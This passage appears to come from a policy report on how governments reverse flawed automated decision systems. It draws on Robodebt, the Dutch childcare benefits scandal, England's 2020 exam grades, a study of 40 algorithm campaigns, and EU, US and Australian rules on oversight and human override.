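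Money also can't remedy a wrongful conviction. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt how much a defendant dishonestly received, and in some cases the amount came from apportionment. In November 2023, two people convicted in such cases were still serving custodial sentences. Anderson found that the bill did not appear to deal directly with convictions. Klapdor reports that the government has contacted some of the people whose prosecutions were affected.

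### The High Court's ruling

A separate dispute concerned how to recalculate a debt. The old law counted income in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Since payslips often don't show when someone earned the money, the department wanted to be able to use the date of payment. It would then be able to recalculate many more debts from the documents available, even where the person had clearly earned the money earlier.

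The tribunal rejected that reading in the August 2024 ruling that the department declined to follow. Unlike the tribunal's Robodebt rulings, this one reached the higher courts. The Federal Court sided with the department in July 2025. The High Court unanimously did the same on 17 June 2026, according to a statement by Michael Lye, the department's secretary.

The ruling settled how staff should recalculate a debt when they have to, but it did not find that apportionment had been lawful all along. For people with suspended debts, it mainly ended the uncertainty over whether a recalculated debt would need to be recalculated again.

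### Compensating Dutch parents

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent it recognised as a victim of the childcare benefits scandal, regardless of how much the parent had lost. Parents could also have their whole file reassessed and claim compensation for further losses.

For some families the reclaimed amount is easy to correct. The mother who was 300 euros short should have repaid 270 euros, but Toeslagen demanded 11,340. If her file still contains the hours of daycare, the price and her payments, an official can work out in minutes that the demand was 11,070 euros too high. But if Toeslagen lost a parent's documents or never checked her entitlement, the file may not contain enough to work out the right amount.

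The fixed sum was meant to avoid this. It is nearly three times what Toeslagen wrongly demanded from the mother in the example, but it may cover only a small part of the damage to a family that lost its home. Claiming the rest requires the same kind of proof as an individual claim over Robodebt. Parents have to show what they earned, owned and owed as long as fifteen years ago, and how much of the decline in their finances the tax authority caused.

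Even with the sum, officials also still had to examine files to decide who was a victim. Nearly 70,000 people had registered by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them. Many parents waited years for an assessment, and some went to court because the agency had missed its legal deadlines. In 2020 the government had set aside 500 million euros for the whole operation. Five years later it expected the operation to cost more than ten times as much and to last until at least 2027.

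An official can quickly check whether a debt was calculated from averaged income, and a mistake costs the state a few thousand dollars at most. To decide whether a Dutch parent was treated harshly or simply owed money, an official has to judge the entire file, and 30,000 euros depends on the decision. A smaller first payment with a looser test might have reached families sooner, but the government could hardly withdraw the larger sum once it had promised it.

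## How to keep a deployment reversible

Reversibility is how quickly, cheaply and completely an institution can stop using a system and undo its effects. It depends heavily on choices the institution makes before anyone has found a fault. Much of the difficulty in repairing past decisions comes from steps nobody took when the system started, such as keeping the payslips behind a debt or recording which formula a hospital used.

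### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why those choices are hard to get right. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases is lead in petrol, which oil companies added because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. Carmakers designed engines that needed leaded fuel, so when people began to worry about its health effects, removing the lead meant changing refineries and engines.

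Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, so he advised decision-makers to assume they might be wrong and to prefer options they could correct later. The table lists his criteria, with examples from earlier sections.

| Criterion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | People can discover and correct a mistake quickly and cheaply | An office checks some claims at random and can rerun old ones |
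| Controllability | The system responds to the people in charge of it | When managers pause cancellations, the computer stops cancelling |
| Flexibility | Later choices stay open | An office still has staff who can decide claims unaided |
| Insensitivity to error | A mistake does little damage even before anyone corrects it | A parent who is 300 euros short owes 270 euros, not 11,340 |

The last criterion is easy to overlook because it concerns the decision rule rather than the model. A rule with mild consequences reduces the harm from every later mistake, including those nobody finds.

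The dilemma fits some cases better than others. A hospital can't know how an alert will change its nurses' habits until they have worked with it. But before Robodebt began, Australian officials had legal doubts on file and an analysis showing that debts calculated by averaging income were usually wrong. They went ahead even though they knew enough to change the plan while it was still easy to change. Since ignorance was not their main problem, making the system easy to correct would have been only part of the solution.

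### The value of a way back

Preparing for a reversal costs money, and most systems will never need one. Suppose an Australian department is about to install a new system. Let q be the chance that it will later have to reverse the deployment, R the cost of doing so without preparation, and r the cost with preparation. On average, preparing saves

q × (R − r),

so the department should pay up to that amount. If q is 10%, R is A$50 million and r is A$5 million, the limit is 10% of A$45 million, or A$4.5 million.

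The formula leaves out the harm that people suffer while the department is trying to stop. Suppose a prepared department needs one month to stop and an unprepared one needs twelve, and the fault costs the public A$2 million a month. The eleven extra months add A$22 million to the cost of being unprepared, and the limit rises to 10% of A$67 million, or A$6.7 million. A department that looks only at its own budget will ignore the extra A$22 million, because the public bears it.

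The formula also assumes that the department will reverse the system in either case. Suppose that leaving the fault in place would do A$20 million of harm. An unprepared department would have to spend A$50 million to prevent that harm, and even a conscientious official might advise against it. A prepared department would spend A$5 million and fix the problem. Preparation now saves only A$15 million, so the limit falls to A$1.5 million, but preparation also determines whether the department corrects the error at all. When someone argues that a bad system is too expensive to replace, some of that expense may come from an earlier failure to prepare.

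The people who want the system are usually the ones who estimate q, the chance of a reversal. If they put it at 2%, the limit drops to A$900,000. An agency that runs 20 systems, each with an independent 10% chance of a reversal, has an 88% chance of having to reverse at least one. It can also spread much of the cost of reversibility across them, since one good logging system or one team of trained staff can serve several programmes.

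### Measures and their costs

An error can persist because someone refuses the correction, because the correction reaches only part of the workflow, or because past decisions remain in force. Different measures help with each cause.

| Measure | Mainly helps against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log of inputs, scores and versions for each decision | Past decisions left in force | Privacy risk |
| Thresholds as settings, with an owner and a review date | Partial correction | Analysts' time |
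| Register of everyone who uses a score | Partial correction, past decisions | Slower access for colleagues |
| Trained staff and a rehearsed manual process | Refusal | Salaries |
| No savings in the budget before an evaluation | Refusal | A gap in this year's budget |
| Expiry dates | Refusal | Renewals, and the loss of some good systems |
| Rulings that trigger a review of similar cases | Refusal, past decisions | Lawyers' time, slower collection of real debts |

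A useful log records the facts of a case as they stood on the day of the decision, the score, and the versions of the model, threshold and rule. If an office then discovers a fault in version 3 of the model, it can list everyone that version scored and run their cases again. At five kilobytes each, 100,000 decisions take up only half a gigabyte. The more serious problem is that the log is another file of personal data, and such files can harm the people listed in them, as the Dutch fraud register did.

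One way to limit the risk is to keep the log only as long as the decision can still hurt someone. For Australian welfare debts, that could be a lifetime. In 2016, Parliament repealed a six-year limit on court action to recover them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. With such a limit, the department could eventually close a debt and delete its log at the same time. But a log can't supply facts that nobody collected, so even a perfect record of the waitress's case would contain only a yearly total.

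A threshold is harder to change when programmers have written the number 60 separately into the letters, the payment program and the monthly lists. If all three read it from one setting, an official can change it in an afternoon. But it is then also easy to lower the threshold to keep investigators busy or meet a savings target, so the setting needs a named owner and a record of each change and the reason for it. The owner should review the threshold whenever the model changes, and on a fixed date even if it hasn't. The Royal Commission proposed something similar for groups that an agency means to exclude from a compliance check. It wanted Services Australia to document those groups and put the mechanism for excluding them into the technical specification, so that nobody has to remember to exclude them.

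A register of users is meant to reveal undeclared consumers, the people and programs that use a score without its owners' knowledge. It goes out of date quickly if users are added but never removed. An office could grant access for a year at a time, ask users to state their purpose when they renew, and require them to confirm that they have applied each correction. If the process is too slow, though, people will copy scores from a colleague's spreadsheet, and the register won't record their use.

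A system is harder to call indispensable when staff are trained to work without it. Suppose an office receives 2,000 claims a week, and a caseworker needs an hour and a half to decide one without the model. Deciding 2% of claims this way to stay in practice would take 60 hours a week, less than two full-time jobs. If the model were switched off completely, deciding every claim would take 3,000 hours a week, or about 80 people. No office will keep 80 people in reserve, so staff should also use a rehearsal to decide what to do without them. The office might pay claimants based on what they declare and check the details later. It would overpay some people, but nobody would miss a rent payment because the model was switched off.

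An institution that spends a system's expected savings in advance gives itself a reason to refuse a correction. It can avoid this by leaving the savings out of its budget forecasts until someone has measured them. The drawback is that a minister who needs an offset this year won't get one, and the finance department may be reluctant to pay for a system with no forecast savings. As a compromise, each budget could count only what the system saved the year before. The Australian government would then have counted on something much closer to the A$406 million that Robodebt saved than the A$4,772 million in its budgets.

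When a deployment has an expiry date, its supporters have to persuade the institution to continue it, instead of its critics having to persuade the institution to stop. But renewal can become a formality, and a useful system could lapse because the responsible official was on leave. To reduce both risks, the institution could require a few figures for every renewal, such as the share of appeals that succeeded, and refer a missed deadline to a senior official instead of shutting the system down immediately.

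Stored outputs can have expiry dates too. If the school cook's "high risk" flag had expired after a year, it would have stopped affecting her even if she never knew it existed. But automatic expiry would harm people whom a flag protects. Services Australia marks the files of people who may struggle to deal with it, for example because of illness. The Royal Commission recommended that these marks never expire automatically and that staff talk to the person before removing one. It seems reasonable to let only flags that record suspicion expire by default.

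The last measure in the table would make tribunal rulings affect other cases. For example, after the third ruling against a method on the same ground, an agency might have three months to appeal or stop using the method on anyone else. The Royal Commission suggested giving a department the same amount of time to finalise draft legal advice or record why it won't. It also recommended that Services Australia stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly says otherwise. Under the measure on rulings, a mistaken ruling could delay the collection of thousands of genuine debts, but the government could still collect them a few months late.

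The technical measures alone would not have ended Robodebt. The department had already managed without averaging in many cases for half of 2017, but it lacked a strong enough reason to stop. The measures on savings, expiry dates and rulings are the most likely to provide one. A hospital with a sepsis model, by contrast, has probably not promised large savings, so a well-maintained threshold may do more for its patients than any expiry date.

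### Campaigns against 40 algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines how institutions abandon algorithms. It covers 40 campaigns against systems ranging from chatbots and hiring tools to predictive policing, some learned from data and some written by hand. By the time of the study, owners had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16.

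Those numbers don't mean that 60% of campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields and stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new themes. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it. This includes the policing software PredPol, although dozens of American cities still had contracts with the company after others had left.

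The study's findings about speed are more useful. The researchers built a timeline for each case and compared systems that ended within days with those that took years to end.

| | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Customers who use the product themselves | People whom an agency scores, often without their knowledge |
| Links to other systems | Stand-alone product | Part of a larger bureaucratic process |
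| Complaints | Public, with press coverage | Private |
| Outside testing | Anyone can try the system | Only staff have access |
| How it ends | The owner decides, or lawmakers ban it | A court applies older laws |

Arkansas introduced an algorithm that sharply cut the hours of home care for some disabled people, and nobody in the state government could explain one recipient's cut. It took three years and a court ruling to get rid of the algorithm. Officials had no replacement ready, so they then scrambled to set up another way of allocating care. In Idaho, lawyers for people in a similar position worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts before they reached a settlement.

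Oregon was much quicker to give up a tool for screening child-abuse reports. Its human services department decided to drop the tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, though the project had been running for four years by then. Missouri published its plans for a home-care algorithm before using it, which gave legal aid groups time to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients with help from the patients' nurses. Such early notice sometimes led owners to drop a system before it had harmed anyone, when Collingridge would have expected dropping it to be easiest.

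Withdrawing a system quickly does not always undo its deployment completely. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after users showed that it gave dangerous advice. But the charity had dismissed its hotline staff shortly before, so withdrawing the chatbot did not bring back the earlier service. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, and a larger company later bought some of its technology.

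Most owners also did not revisit past decisions. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not re-examine the applicants whom an abandoned hiring tool had rejected, and child-welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, but nothing to hundreds of others with similar cuts. The exception was Idaho, where the settlement guaranteed people the care budgets they had before the algorithm reduced them.

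The comparison has weaknesses. Consumer products are more often stand-alone, are easier for outsiders to test, and belong to companies that fear losing customers, and 40 hand-picked cases aren't enough to tell which of these differences matters most. The study also relied on public documents, and few owners explained why they had stopped. Public accounts can also exaggerate an algorithm's role. For example, the study says the Dutch government paid 30,000 euros to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused of fraud, but most of those parents probably came to Toeslagen's attention in some other way. Still, it makes sense that a system other processes depend on would be slow to remove, and the researchers therefore advise owners to limit such dependencies and budget for a back-up plan.

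### England's exam grades in 2020

The quickest large-scale repair of past decisions in the same set of cases took four days. The British government cancelled England's school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers instead sent the exam boards a grade for every student in each subject, and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected many teachers to grade generously, so it adopted a statistical formula that didn't use machine learning and based each school's range of grades largely on its results in earlier years. The boards then gave out those grades in the order of the teachers' rankings.

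Suppose a teacher gave an A to five students in a class of 20, at a school where two in 20 usually got one. If the class was otherwise typical of the school, the top two kept their A and the other three got a lower grade, however good their work was. For very small classes, the boards relied more on the teachers' grades, which favoured private schools.

Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the ones teachers had given. After protests across the country, the government announced on 17 August that students would get the teacher's grade, or the formula's if that was higher.

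The boards could do this so fast because they already had a second grade on file for every student. Nobody had to mark any work, find missing records or estimate what would have happened otherwise. The boards had the teachers' grades because the process needed them as an input, not because anyone had planned to fall back on them. Even so, they were a much better fallback than anything the Australian government had for Robodebt.

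The university places were harder to restore. During those four days, universities had turned away students who missed their required grades and had given their places to others. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but that did not create more laboratory benches or hospital placements, and some students had to wait a year. The new grades also had faults. The share of A-level grades that were A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and students with strict teachers were now at a disadvantage to those with generous ones.

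Most of this damage happened after the grades had left the exam boards. Scotland had dropped a similar method two days before the English results came out, so there was still time to hold the grades back from universities while someone checked them. A short delay between producing a score and acting on it is often the easiest way to keep a deployment reversible, because errors can be corrected before they affect any decisions.

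### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, cut or reclaim benefits. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. If a provider, usually the developer, learns that its system breaks the rules, *Article 20* requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell the organisations that use it.

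Neither duty applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first date was originally 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a regulation published only nine days before then, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards on how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management.

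Once in force, the two articles should make it harder to keep using a system known to be faulty. They will do less about partial corrections. The duty to inform covers the organisation that runs the system, but a housing department with a copied list may never hear of the problem. Stopping the system also doesn't cancel existing debts. It is unclear, too, what a safe state would be in a benefits office. If stopping the model also stops the payments that wait for its scores, claimants would be worse off, so the office has to decide in advance what happens to them.

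These rules may not cover hand-written formulas. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Toeslagen's risk model would fit that definition, but Robodebt's division calculation probably would not.

An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards for these systems, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight with a fail-safe, and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these conditions. This amounts to a form of expiry date, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

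### Australia's reform plans

Australia has had the most direct reason to write such rules. In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and the government accepted both recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 and summarised it in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* lists the framework among the government's plans but gives no date for it. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates that list to 20 July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported.

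Some narrower rules are further along. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will have to disclose key details about automated decisions, according to *Automated Decision Making* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2025). The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, says that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. Officials have to consider the need for this authority before the drafters start work, when the plan is still easy to change, and that may prevent some unlawful systems.

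In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess the risks before automating a decision, tell people about it and explain the result. The bill would also require a human override for high-risk uses, create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them. It would generally forbid agencies to automate decisions that call for discretion. That ban would have applied to the 964 people whose benefits a computer cancelled after the law changed from "must" to "may". The bill has not passed, and private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

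Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) gives aged care as the reason for acting now. When older Australians apply for help at home, an assessor enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and a program decides how much funding they get. The program follows written rules and uses no machine learning. Guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the results, and the tool had buttons for doing so, according to HelloCare (2025). Under current law, assessors cannot replace a result, even if they think it is plainly wrong.

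This deployment became harder to reverse even though the government still had the people to make the decisions. ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* puts the government's five-year contracts for assessments at A$1.5 billion, so the government is already paying trained assessors to meet the applicants. Restoring the assessors' say would mainly require a change in the law. A bill to do that passed the Senate in 2026 and then stalled (Aged Care Insite, 2026).

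On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the health department had run the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he recommended letting officials replace a clinically inappropriate result with their own decision. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due in January 2027. The Ombudsman did not test how often the tool's results were wrong, so the case for an override rests on what happens to someone who gets a wrong result.

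The table compares the general rules.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duty to stop or override | People already harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts in December 2027 | Staff must be able to halt the system | No provision |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Starts in December 2027 | Provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | No provision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025 | Agency must stop using a system without the safeguards | Individual appeals |
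| Australian government framework | In preparation | Undecided | Undecided |
| Chaney's bill | Before Parliament | Human override for high-risk uses | Individual reviews |

None of these rules clearly requires an institution that finds a fault to search its files for everyone affected. A person has to suspect a mistake and ask for a review, and the Australian tribunal cases showed that a few successful reviews can do little for everyone else. The kidney transplant network did require such a search, but through a special rule it wrote after discovering the problem. The Ombudsman's audits under Chaney's bill might lead to searches in some cases.

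### The risk of protecting worse human practice

People who favour automation reasonably object that human decisions are often slow, inconsistent and biased, yet nobody asks for a way to stop them. If stopping a model is easy and keeping it takes repeated justification, institutions may return to a worse practice after the first bad headline. Australia's health department defends its aged-care tool partly on these grounds, arguing that funding is limited and that standard rules treat people in the same situation alike. Johnson and colleagues did not measure whether people got better decisions after an owner abandoned an algorithm, so their study can't rule out a return to worse practice.

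An office that can reverse a system doesn't have to, and a good log helps it make an informed choice. Suppose a model decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, while caseworkers would get 100 wrong. The office then discovers that 30 of the model's errors affect the 100 claimants with quarterly wages.

| Option | Errors among quarterly filers | Errors among the other 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model for everyone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
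| Return to caseworkers for everyone | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Caseworkers for quarterly filers only | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Switching the model off would double the errors, so the objection is right about that option. But an office that can send one group of claims to its caseworkers and leave the rest to the model does better than with either method alone. To do this, it needs a log to identify the group and trained staff to take over those claims. Without both, it has to choose between using the model for every claim and switching it off.

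The fallback can be human judgement, the previous version of the model, or a simpler formula. When American hospitals stopped using race in the formula for estimating kidney function, they kept using a formula rather than going back to doctors' guesses.

The same tests should apply to human practice. Dutch officials, not the risk model, failed to send parents the reminders that the law required. A log of the officials' decisions and an expiry date on their guidelines might have exposed the failure years earlier. An institution that requires records and reviews only of its software will find only the software's errors, and may well conclude that people make fewer.

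People can disagree about which practice is worse. According to Johnson and colleagues, some buyers wanted an algorithm because nurses had "too much empathy" to cut patients' hours of care. A government that wants to spend less would see those nurses as a source of error, but a patient who can't get out of bed alone would disagree. Better data won't settle that argument, and an automated system can end it unnoticed by making the cuts normal. The next government can decide differently if the nurses are still there and still know how to assess a patient.

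The objection is strongest where money for standby staff would otherwise go to people who need help. In October 2025, about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. An agency in that position shouldn't keep a second workforce idle in case a well-tested tool fails. It can shrink the reserve as fair comparisons build up evidence that the tool makes fewer serious mistakes than people do, provided applicants can still reach someone with the power to change a result.
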